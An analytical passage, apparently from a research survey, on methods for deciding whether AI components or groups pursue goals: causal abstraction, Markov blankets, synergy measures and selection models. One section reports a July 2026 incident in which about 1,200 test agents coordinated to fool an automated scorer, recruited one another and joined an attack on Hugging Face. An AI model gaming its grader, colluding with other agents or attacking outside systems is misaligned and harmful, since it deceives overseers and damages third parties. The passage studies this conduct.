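An agent can also influence its goal through the rule it follows, even when no single decision affects that goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a two-agent case where this causes their procedure to go wrong.

In a version with two of the forty agents, agent 12 passes jobs to agent 30 and can compress them first without penalty. Agent 30 has to reserve a large or a small machine before it sees the jobs. It prefers the small one if the jobs will fit, and agent 12 benefits if the large one stays free. Compressing today's jobs cannot free the large machine for agent 12, because agent 30 has already made its reservation. But if agent 12 always compresses its jobs, agent 30 will learn to reserve the small machine.

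The procedure labels both agent 12's choice and its utility as chance variables. To test whether agent 12's rule responds to the value of the large machine, the experimenter holds all other rules fixed, including agent 30's. This blocks agent 12's only route to its goal, because compressing jobs then has no effect on which machine is free. Agent 12 therefore has no reason to respond to the machine's value.

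Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the procedure to such cases. With the operator's help, the observer could vary the value of the large machine once with agent 30's rule frozen and once with agent 30 free to adapt. If agent 12 responds only when agent 30 can adapt, it is probably acting through agent 30's rule. This problem could be common among the forty agents because they rewrite one another's rules directly.

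### Summary variables and changing graphs

One remedy is to use summary variables that keep their meaning when the connections change. This is a form of coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few. The observer needs records of totals, such as idle capacity, late jobs and rejected jobs, and a way to change those totals.

The observer should then produce the same total in different ways and check that the effects are the same. For example, 100 idle units could be ten on each of ten machines or one on each of 100. A job that needs five units on one machine can start only in the first arrangement. If the agents respond differently to the two arrangements, total idle capacity is too crude a variable. The arrangement may no longer matter after a rewrite if the agents learn to split jobs into single units.

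Another remedy is to let the causal graph change over time. This requires recording the same variables throughout and running experiments at different times. The observer splits the record wherever behaviour seems to shift, draws a graph for each period and compares them. Alternatively, the observer can keep one graph and add the period as a variable. An arrow from the period to idle capacity then means that idle capacity responds differently to its causes in different periods.

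Drawing a separate graph for each period takes a lot of data, because each period must contain enough experiments to support its own graph. The graph will also seem to change even if the connections stay the same. Six variables make 30 ordered pairs, so if each test has a 5 per cent chance of finding an arrow that isn't there, a period with no real arrows will show 1.5 on average. Adding the period as a variable uses the data more efficiently, but it shows only that a rule changed, not why. Both methods need further assumptions to handle a variable that exists in only some of the periods.

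### Looking for a boundary with Markov blankets

Instead of drawing the boundary themselves, observers can look for one in the data. A Markov blanket around a set of variables z is a set b that contains everything the remaining variables s could tell an observer about z:

$$p(s,z\mid b)=p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b)$$

In a causal graph without loops, the Markov blanket of a variable is its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a burglar alarm that detects movement. A burglar or a cat can cause the movement, and a power surge can also set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, once the alarm has gone off, learning about a surge makes movement less likely,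 but it would be odd to call the surge part of a physical boundary around the movement.

Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets of this kind "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced them as a tool for reasoning about probabilities. They use "Friston blankets" for blankets that are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its surroundings. This second use comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which self-organising systems minimise a quantity related to surprise. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that treating a Pearl blanket as a physical boundary requires philosophical premises beyond the mathematics.

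Defenders of the framework disagree. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that the two kinds of blanket are the same idea in different mathematical settings. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) accepts the distinction but treats it as a continuum. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems become larger, at least for "soft" blankets that are not completely sealed. *On Bayesian mechanics* likewise concludes that essentially all physical systems have blankets.

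If almost any large system would have a blanket, blankets are less useful for detecting agents, and an observer who finds one around eight of the forty agents has learned very little. The observer also has to choose the variables. Spector and Graham (2022) object that the free energy principle does not specify which large-scale or small-scale variables to use. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) adds that flexible definitions of the blanket obscure the difference between observing and intervening, and places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

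Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that blankets are everywhere and look for the partition that gives the simplest description of the whole system. Their method also allows the boundary to move:

1. Record the behaviour of every small element over time, and set a maximum number of objects.
2. Label each element at each moment as interior, boundary or environment. An element cannot go from the interior to the environment without first becoming part of the boundary.
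3. Fit equations in which the interior and the environment affect each other only through the boundary.
4. Alternate between updating the labels and the equations. Repeat this at least ten times from the beginning and keep the result with the best score, which favours simpler descriptions.

One test of the new method used a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in from one side knocks one out on the other. An earlier method with fixed boundaries always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new method usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Its second most common result labelled the still balls as the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Both are sensible ways to divide the cradle, so the data did not single out one boundary.

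In a simulated burning fuse, the method tracked the flame as it moved through the material and identified when the flame went out. This answers the objection that blankets cannot describe things whose material keeps changing. But a flame has no obvious goal, so the result also shows that the method detects objects rather than agents.

The most relevant test for a self-reorganising system used a simulated cell made of particles. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the method found five. Two of these, a simple membrane and a complex membrane, were the same membrane before and after it changed shape. If the forty agents reorganised, the method might similarly count one continuing group as two.

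Beck and Ramstead say their version is unreliable for prediction. It treats nonlinear effects as noise, and its labels soon become uninformative without new data. An outside observer of the forty agents could not run it, because it requires a record of each agent's behaviour. With the operator's logs, the observer could try it, but would have to include the scheduler, whose influence on every agent could otherwise look like a direct connection between the inside and the outside of a group.

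### The forty agents at three levels

Suppose the forty agents form five routing groups of eight. Each group handles one kind of job, and its members rewrite only one another's rules. The operator shares the logs, and the observer again makes it useless to stop copies. The results might look like this:

| Level | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 12 | It keeps stopping copies until another agent rewrites its rule | Does not adapt by itself |
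| Its routing group | Within days, it turns jobs away instead, but not if deadlines are relaxed | Adapts in order to finish jobs on time |
| The whole pool | Idle capacity returns to 100 units | Seems to be pursuing 100 idle units |

The verdicts for agent 12 and its group differ because when another member rewrites agent 12's rule, the change comes from outside agent 12 but from inside the group. Two observers can therefore agree on every event and still disagree about whether the system adapted, if one draws the boundary around agent 12 and the other around the group. They might disagree about a thermostat in the same way if only one of them counted its designers as part of the system.

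The verdict for the whole pool is the least secure because it doesn't account for punctuality. Each group might be keeping 20 units free so that its own jobs finish on time, which would add up to 100 without anything pursuing that total. To check this, the observer can stop sending one kind of job and withdraw the machines that group was using and 20 idle units, which reduces idle capacity to 80. Idle capacity will stay at 80 if each of the other four groups keeps only its own 20 units free. If it rises back to 100, something is maintaining the total, although this could still be the scheduler.

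The group's verdict also needs checking, since the observer may have drawn the groups badly. The operator could make it useless to stop copies for the eight agents in one group and, at another time, for eight agents spread across all five. If the agents adapt equally well in both cases, the group boundary adds nothing to the explanation. If they adapt much better when they belong to the same group, the boundary helps to predict what they do. (The next section discusses a formal test of whether a group-level model is faithful to its members.)

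A credible verdict should also hold when connections change. If agent 12 moves to another group, the group hypothesis predicts that the agent's behaviour will soon depend on the new group's deadlines instead of the old group's. The observer should record this prediction, along with the variables and boundaries, before the agent moves. Observers at all three levels can then predict the same result, such as how many jobs the agents will reject in the next shortage, and compare their accuracy.

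## Deciding whether a group of components acts as one agent

When the eight agents in a routing group adapt together, an observer can describe them as eight agents or as one. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational decision-maker in place of the group, correctly predicts what the group does, even after someone intervenes.

### Replacing a group with one decision-maker

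The simpler model has to be a causal abstraction of the detailed one, which means that it leaves out detail without giving wrong answers about interventions. An observer can check this in four steps:

1. Match each variable in the simple model to its own set of variables in the detailed model. For a routing group, "share of jobs rejected" could stand for eight agents' separate decisions.
2. Choose a function τ that turns the detailed values into simple ones, such as an average of the eight rejection rates.
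3. Choose a function ω that translates interventions. Relaxing eight agents' deadlines might become "relax the group's deadline".
4. Intervene on the detailed system, and check that the simple model predicts the summarised result every time.

In symbols, the simple model must satisfy

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\mid \mathrm{do}(y)\big)=P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*\mid \mathrm{do}(\omega(y))\big)$$

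where V and V* are the variables of the two models and y is any intervention that ω can translate. If the agents could settle into several stable patterns, the simple model must allow exactly the same ones.

The decision-maker in the simple model must also be rational, which usually means it chooses the best policy for some utility function under every setting of the other rules. Since any policy is rational for a constant utility function, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two of those settings. A group that rejects 5 per cent of jobs under all conditions fails. The condition is fairly weak, because a policy that varied for no reason would still pass if the observer paired it with a constant utility function.

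The paper proves that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if no member's rule ever responds to changes in other rules. The proof assumes that every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the simple model keeps everything the members observe. Under these assumptions, changing the group's circumstances leaves every member's rule unchanged, so the group's policy doesn't change either.

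The assumption about what the members observe fails if the simple model records only total idle capacity. If a new scheduler spread the 100 units too thinly for large jobs, as in the previous section's example, the agents would stop starting large jobs. The group would then seem to have changed its policy in the simple model, even though no agent's rule had changed. The result also cannot rule out a collective agent among the forty agents, because they rewrite one another's rules.

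### An actor and a critic

In the learning program from the previous section, the actor maximises the critic's rating and the critic minimises its prediction error, so neither part maximises the true reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the whole program can still validly be described as one agent, at least when it makes a single decision.

In their version, action 0 or action 1 leads to state 0 or state 1, and each state brings a reward with some probability. If s_a is the probability that action a leads to state 1, and r₀ and r₁ are the probabilities of a reward in the two states, the critic's best prediction is

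$$q(a)=r_0(1-s_a)+r_1s_a$$

Suppose that state 0 brings a reward 20 per cent of the time and state 1 brings one 90 per cent of the time. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.6. The critic predicts 0.41 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to action 0. A model with one agent that maximises the true reward compares the same two numbers, so its predicted choice matches the actor's for every setting of the probabilities.

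The one-agent model represents changes to the states and rewards, but not tampering with the critic. If someone froze the critic before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1 and earn a reward 48 per cent of the time instead of 69 per cent. The program therefore behaves as one reward-seeking agent only while the critic can relearn.

The example also shows that checking each component separately can miss an incentive of the whole program. A standard graphical test for single agents suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state. The one-agent model shows that the whole program has one, because the state determines the reward.

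### Countries that vote on pollution

Few groups match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group can approximate one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and citizen i of country c has the utility

$$U_{ci}=a_{ci}q_c-b_{ci}q_c^2-d_{ci}Q^2$$

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The simple model treats each country as one agent whose utility has the same form, with parameters A_c, B_c and D_c. If every country then does the best it can given the others' choices, country c pollutes

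$$q_c=\frac{A_c}{2B_c}-\frac{D_c}{B_c}Q$$

The interventions reduced how much citizens gained from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learned from 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a change in each country's ratio A_c/B_c. The researchers tested the model on 500 new interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the result that would occur with no intervention.

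Three voting rules were tested. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting the best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting rule | Error of baseline | Error of country model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
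| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The first result is mostly a check on the method, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives the kind of utility function that the country model assumes. Median voting is not guaranteed to produce such a function, so its result is more informative. Under random dictator, a country has no fixed preferences, and a single prediction cannot closely match an outcome that depends on a lottery.

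However, these percentages are weaker evidence for collective agency than they look. For any five pollution levels, some choice of the five ratios A_c/B_c reproduces them exactly, and the network could use data on all 1,000 citizens to choose each ratio. The network could probably fit a predictable voting rule that served no goal equally well. A stricter test would let each country's ratio depend only on its own citizens and check whether the model predicts how the country responds to changes abroad.

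### Two agents with the same goal

An observer can also merge agents that should stay separate. Suppose a person and a robot are moving a sofa, and each has to choose the front or the back door without conferring. Each values the result at 2 if both choose the front door, 1 if both choose the back door and 0 if they choose different doors. Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure merges the two into one agent, because both decisions respond to the same utility.

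But a single agent that controlled both choices would always use the front door. The person and the robot can get stuck at the back door, because if either switches alone, the value falls from 1 to 0. Jørgensen and colleagues use the same payoffs to show that a one-agent model can fail for two agents with identical goals. The one-agent model is not a faithful abstraction of the pair because it has only one of the pair's two stable patterns.

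If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick the front door, and the one-agent model becomes valid. Whether two agents with the same goal form a collective agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other. This could matter for AI systems that deal with copies of themselves or can read one another's parameters.

These results all describe groups that have reached an equilibrium, in which no member gains by changing its policy alone. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that agents that are still learning can instead cycle through strategies, and that their models do not capture this cycling. The forty agents may well cycle like this, since every rewrite can give another agent a reason to change.

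### What the members reveal only together

An observer without a causal model can instead test statistically whether the members together provide information about the future that none of them provides alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the members together provide such information about an outcome relevant to the system's task.

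Information decomposition splits what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about an outcome Y into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Redundant}+\text{Unique}_1+\text{Unique}_2+\text{Synergistic}$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the sources and the outcome, which is how many fewer bits it takes on average to encode the outcome when the sources are known. Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together.

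For example, suppose two agents vote yes or no at random, and a job starts if their votes match. One vote alone gives no information about whether the job will start, but both votes together determine it, so the full 1 bit is synergistic. If the agents instead always voted the same way and the job started on a yes, the 1 bit would be redundant.

The split often depends on the measure. Suppose the agents vote independently again and the job starts only if both vote yes. The two votes together carry 0.81 bits about the outcome, and each vote alone carries 0.31. One common measure counts those 0.31 bits as redundant, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Another defines synergy as how much someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either vote, and gives 0.31 bits. Riedl and Rosas therefore ask researchers to name their measure and check the result with a second one.

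The full decomposition becomes unmanageable with six or more sources. A cheaper test for larger groups uses a summary V of the whole group, such as its idle capacity, and the behaviour X_k of each member:

$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

If Ψ is positive, the group's present state carries more information about its next state than the sum of what the members carry individually. A negative value is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts information the members share once for each member that carries it. If ten agents all carry the same 0.1 bits about the next state, the formula subtracts 1 bit, even though together they carry only 0.1 bits.

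### Ten language models guessing a sum

Riedl applied these measures to the guessing game from the first section. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not know the others' guesses or how many others there are. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to respond differently from one another.

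He ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition received only the rules. In the second condition each agent also had a persona, and in the third it had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

As a control, Riedl compared the real data with two kinds of shuffled data. One mixed up which agent made each guess, destroying any stable roles. The other shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, keeping each agent's own pattern but destroying the coordination between them.

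With the group's error as the summary V, the typical value of Ψ was above zero in all three conditions, though the evidence was weakest in the third (p = 0.02, compared with p < 0.000001 in the other two). The combined result for all 600 groups was highly significant, but only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the test individually at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. An observer testing a single group, such as the forty agents, could easily miss an effect of this size.

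A second measure gave a different ranking. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only in the third condition, and even there no better than the guesses of the best pair among them. Riedl suggests that the agents were each adjusting to the shared feedback instead of forming more complicated arrangements.

The groups in the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often they found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both succeeded more often. Riedl interprets redundancy as agreement on the goal and synergy as a division of roles. He found broadly similar patterns with three other capable models, but groups using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B mostly kept overshooting the target.

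### From coordination to a shared goal

Riedl and Rosas rank evidence for emergence by whether researchers can detect an effect, locate it, identify its cause, control it and predict new cases. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so his experiments provide evidence about causes as well as correlations. The ranking lists only a conjecture for prediction. Because Riedl co-wrote these standards, they are not an independent check on his work. Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy in recorded behaviour does not reveal which mechanism produced it.

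Even the strongest evidence of synergy would not establish that agents share a goal. Suppose agents 12 and 30 each avoid a machine while the other is using it. They coordinate well, and an observer may need both schedules to predict how busy the machine will be, but each agent may care only about its own jobs. The agents in the guessing game do share a goal, but only because the rules set the same target for all of them.

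To show that the two agents share a goal, the observer must first name an outcome for the pair, such as keeping the machine's queue short. The observer can then make taking turns useless, for example by slowing the machine after every change of user. Agents that want a short queue should find another arrangement, but agents that only want their own jobs done might do the same. To separate these explanations, the observer can give agent 12 a machine of its own, so that the queue no longer affects its jobs. If agent 12 cares only about those jobs, it should stop accommodating agent 30. If it still accepts delays to keep the queue short, a shared goal becomes more plausible.

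The observer also has to compare the one-agent model with a model of separate agents that have their own goals. The observer can fit both models to the results of half the interventions and compare their predictions for the other half. If the separate-agents model predicts the group's behaviour just as well, assuming a shared goal adds no predictive value.

### The message board of July 2026

In the July 2026 incident mentioned in the first section, agents faced conflicts between their own tasks and a group project. OpenAI had intended them to work alone on a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. According to METR, many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Those agents shared the objective of making the automated scorer pass them anyway.

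The agents organised much of this work themselves. One agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed shared markers such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, although they sometimes came into conflict. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined quickly.

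Much of this behaviour could come from hundreds of agents with the same individual goal, without any group goal. Each agent was trying to pass its own test, and a general method for fooling the scorer would have helped all of them. When METR examined the reasons agents gave for joining the attack, the most common was to learn how the scorer worked.

Better evidence comes from agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes how this agent promised to take part in such an experiment, tried to delay, and decided to keep its promise after another agent reminded it. However, recruiters often looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose, so these agents may have given up very little. The evidence would be stronger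 if agents with a good chance of passing had volunteered just as often.

Grinbaum concludes that the group had "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Its projects and conventions outlasted individual members, and later agents treated them as reasons to act. But its membership kept changing, and it had no unified way of making decisions. He cautions that the reasons agents write down may not be the real causes of their behaviour. METR adds that its investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

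The end of the attack is equally hard to interpret. Around the start of 12 July, many agents' runs stopped, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified, and activity directed at Hugging Face then fell sharply. A group with a robust goal might have replaced its coordinators, but the attack had produced little that helped to fool the scorer, so the remaining agents may have dropped a method that was not working.

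An experiment in a secure copy of the test could separate these explanations better than the record can. The experimenter could guarantee some agents a pass and leave them on the message board. Agents that cared only about their own results would then have no reason to keep working. Any that did keep working might be pursuing the group's project or just helping their peers, an inclination that METR also found. To tell which, the experimenter could have another agent ask them for help with something that would set the project back. An agent that only liked to help would probably agree, while one that was pursuing the project should refuse.

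## Selection among components that looks like goal pursuit

A population can move steadily towards an outcome even though none of its members represents that outcome or ever changes its behaviour. Suppose 200 small programs share the pool of machines in place of the forty agents. One in ten is a saver, which leaves one unit of capacity idle. The rest are heavy users, which use everything they can get. Only 20 units are idle at first, so capacity often runs short, and the heavy users crash more often than the savers. Each saver therefore leaves 1.1 copies a round on average (counting itself if it survives), and each heavy user leaves 1.0. The operator removes surplus programs at random to keep the total at 200.

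The ratio of savers to heavy users starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a tenth each round. Savers make up half the population once 1.1ⁿ = 9, which takes n = ln 9/ln 1.1, or about 23 rounds. By then 100 units are idle. Suppose that shortages stop at 100 idle units, and that above this level heavy users leave more copies because they finish more jobs. Idle capacity will then stay close to 100 units. Chance could upset this in a small pool, since a few crashes could wipe out all four savers among forty programs, but the calculations below leave out chance.

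### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits a change in a population's average into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

Here z is the trait (the idle capacity a program leaves), w is the number of copies the program leaves, and Δz is the difference in z between the program and its copies. The covariance term measures differential copying and is positive if programs with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures change within lineages.

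In the first round, z is 1 for savers and 0 for heavy users, so its average is 0.1. The average number of copies is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01, and the covariance is 0.1 × 1.1 − 1.01 × 0.1 = 0.009. Differential copying therefore adds 0.009/1.01 = 0.0089 to the average of z. Copies behave exactly like their parents, so change within lineages adds nothing. Idle capacity rises from 20 units to 21.8.

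Now suppose all programs leave the same number of copies, but one heavy user in 101 learns to save. The covariance is zero, and change within lineages adds 0.9/101 = 0.0089. Idle capacity again rises to 21.8 units, so an observer who sees only the total cannot tell selection from learning.

The split describes what happened but doesn't explain why. Savers might leave more copies only because they happen to run on more reliable machines. Change within lineages includes copying errors, so a large change there does not show that anything learned.

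### Following lineages

An observer can separate selection from adaptation by giving every program an identifier, recording its parent, and measuring its behaviour at the start and end of its life. If behaviour stays the same within each lineage and only the lineages' shares of the population change, selection explains the trend. If individual programs behave differently by the end of their lives, they have adapted.

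Without the operator's logs, an observer usually cannot tell which program came from which. Even with full logs, the observer has to decide what counts as a lineage. If agent 12 overwrites agent 30's routing rule with its own, agent 30's behaviour has changed, but agent 12's rule has also been copied. In the Price equation, this event counts as change within a lineage if the units are agents, and as differential copying if the units are rules.

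The setup of some experiments with language models creates this ambiguity. In Suzuki and Arita (2025), *Evolutionary ecology of words*, each agent carries a word, a language model decides which of two neighbouring words wins, and the winning word replaces the other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated users who learn by copying the choice of model and the general instructions of more successful users, so the instructions undergo selection.

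### Prompts and small models under selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied selection among agents that could not learn. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, answered one arithmetic question a round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. They had no memory, received no feedback, and never learned how the market paid.

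Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged one unit per token of output and had no penalty for mistakes. In the second market, an agent that used 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition without money, chance decided which two agents were removed each round and whose prompts replaced theirs.

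The averages over ten runs were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though it paid the same for right and wrong answers. Agents that wrote out less of their working used fewer tokens and made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. By the end, prompts in this market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". An observer who guessed that the goal was to give wrong answers would have seen the population move steadily towards it.

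Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more careful. The Price equation would count this as change within lineages, although no agent learned anything. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, but the difference in token use could have been due to chance. The loss of lineages is weak evidence of selection by itself, because about two thirds of the founding lineages disappeared even in the neutral condition. The loss was much greater in the token market, where every final agent descended from one founder in eight of the ten runs.

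The experiment used a single model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose the payment rules themselves. The result shows that selection can produce such a trend in agents that know nothing about it, but gives little indication of how often this happens in real markets.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes very small language models that copy themselves. Each model writes a string that is both the program for training its successor and the text the successor learns to repeat. Mistakes in writing the string are the mutations. Each model in a population of 100 had the same amount of computation and could use whatever remained after its own training to make copies. The share of copies that were exact rose from 5.5 per cent at the start to 92 per cent after 16 generations.

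All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations. Each had deleted a line break and so disabled two settings at once, which by luck made training more effective. The population had also nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 working models in generations one to three.

### Three tests on the 200 programs

The 200 programs pass a perturbation test for having a goal. If the observer withdraws 20 units when 100 are idle, shortages return and the savers start to spread. Idle capacity is back at 100 units once there are 120 savers and 80 heavy users. Reaching that ratio of 1.5 to 1 takes ln 1.5/ln 1.1 rounds, or a little over four. The population also reaches 100 idle units from a start of 20 or 180. Only a start with no savers or no heavy users would reveal the limits of this behaviour, because the mix of programs could then not change.

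The result of comparing description lengths depends on what the observer records. Suppose the observer records only whether idle capacity rises or falls, for 50 rounds when it is below 100 units and 50 when it is above, and idle capacity moves towards 100 every time. This record has the same form as the one for the earlier device that responds to a single cue, so the odds are again about 26 to 1 in favour of "agent".

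If the observer records the exact level, the device description predicts it better than the goal description does. In the first round, idle capacity rises from 20 units to about 22. The goal description predicts only that capacity will rise to at most 100, so it spreads its probability over 80 levels, and encoding the actual level takes 4.4 nats. A device that multiplies the ratio of savers to heavy users by 1.1 predicts the level almost exactly. A system that wanted 100 idle units and could choose its own composition would also have no reason to take 23 rounds to reach them.

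The causal test gives different results for different candidate goals. To test for idle capacity, the observer withdraws every unit that the savers free, so that saving no longer raises the idle total. The shortages continue, heavy users keep crashing, and savers spread until they take over the whole pool. A system that was saving to have 100 idle units would have had a reason to stop, so the test finds no such goal.

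To test whether the population is pursuing a larger number of copies, the operator makes crashes hit savers and heavy users equally often. The savers then stop spreading. The population's composition therefore depends on which behaviour leaves more copies, so by this test the population is pursuing copies. No single saver changes its behaviour in either experiment, so Kenton and colleagues would count a saver as an agent only together with the process that created it.

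### Whether selection is itself an agent

According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of talking about agents in biology. Biologists may treat the products of selection as agents, for example by describing spines as a cactus's strategy against animals that eat it. They may also treat the process of selection as an agent, for example by saying that Mother Nature chooses the best design. Okasha thinks that evidence often justifies the first practice, but that the second tends to cause confusion.

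In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Veit (2021) agrees that treating selection as an agent is "probably more harmful than useful", although he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. By that definition, anyone giving an agential account of the 200 programs has to identify what makes the choice. Shortages crash heavy users more often than savers, but nothing compares the two and chooses one.

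Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, accepts that selection has no foresight and "can only filter". A suitable variant will spread if it appears, but nothing ensures that one will appear. He doubts that this separates selection sharply from an intelligent designer. Some engineers are so set in their habits that they adopt a good solution only if it happens to occur to them, and even the best engineers only approximate an ideal more closely. On this view, selection and an engineer differ in how flexible and how sensitive to reasons they are.

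Dennett also thinks there can be reasons that nobody represents. According to Rouse's *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, he holds that organisms have reasons for what they do even if they cannot represent those reasons to themselves. The reason for the silent calculators' silence, for example, was the charge per token, but neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had information about it.

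Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that attributing beliefs to Mother Nature adds nothing to such explanations, because she simply does what she "desires" to do. The objection suggests an experiment in which the reported figure for idle capacity is false. Agents that act on the figure will respond to the false report, as an earlier section described, but selection among the 200 programs will not, because crashes depend on how much capacity is actually free. There is therefore no need to attribute beliefs to the population. A response to the false figure would not be enough to show belief, however, since a reactive rule that used the figure would also respond.

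Okasha also requires "unity of purpose": an organism counts as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. The 200 programs fail this condition as a group, because savers and heavy users spread at each other's expense. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, similarly allows biologists to treat a group as an agent only if selection within it is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. The pool would meet his condition if all its programs were identical, but selection among them would then have nothing to act on, so continuing selection could not be what made the pool an agent. Wilson replies to Okasha that unity comes in degrees, even in people, so it cannot draw a sharp line.

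The dispute is partly about how to use the word "agent", which no experiment can settle, but experiments can give evidence about whether a system's changes depend only on past copying success or also on expected consequences.

### Four experiments and how they can mislead

With the operator's help, an observer can suspend copying, measure how long adaptation takes, present a new situation, or offer a later gain at the price of a loss now. The hardest case is a "breeder", a program that itself chooses which copies survive in order to keep 100 units idle. The table shows what to expect from selection without foresight, from agents that adapt individually, and from a breeder:

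| Experiment | Selection | Adapting agents | Breeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend copying and replacement | No recovery | Recovery | No recovery |
| Measure the delay | Limited by turnover | Can be faster | Limited by turnover |
| Present a new situation | Waits for a lucky variant | May respond at once | May favour suitable copies at once |
| Offer a later gain for a loss now | Loss-making copies decline | May accept the loss | May protect loss-making copies |

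**Suspending copying.** The operator stops all starting, stopping and replacing of programs, and the observer then withdraws 20 units. If idle capacity stays at 80, the earlier recoveries needed copying. But a breeder would also fail to restore the 100 units, because the operator has removed its only way to do so. The forty agents could fail for the same reason, since they free capacity by stopping copies. To avoid this false negative, the observer can give the system another way to free capacity, such as pausing jobs, and time to learn it before copying is suspended.

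A reactive rule, a scheduler or selection inside each program could cause recovery during the suspension, so recovery does not prove a goal either. Dennett (1974) points out that learning from reward closely resembles natural selection, because responses that succeed become more common. Suspending the copying of programs does not stop this selection among the responses of a single program.

Making replacement random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their neutral condition, may also be better than stopping it. Programs are then still replaced and their copies still vary, so any difference from normal operation is due to which programs get copied.

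Turnover limits how fast selection can work. If the operator's logs record that 10 of the 200 programs were replaced in a round, selection among programs can have added at most 10 savers. If idle capacity recovers by 20 units in that round, something else must have contributed.

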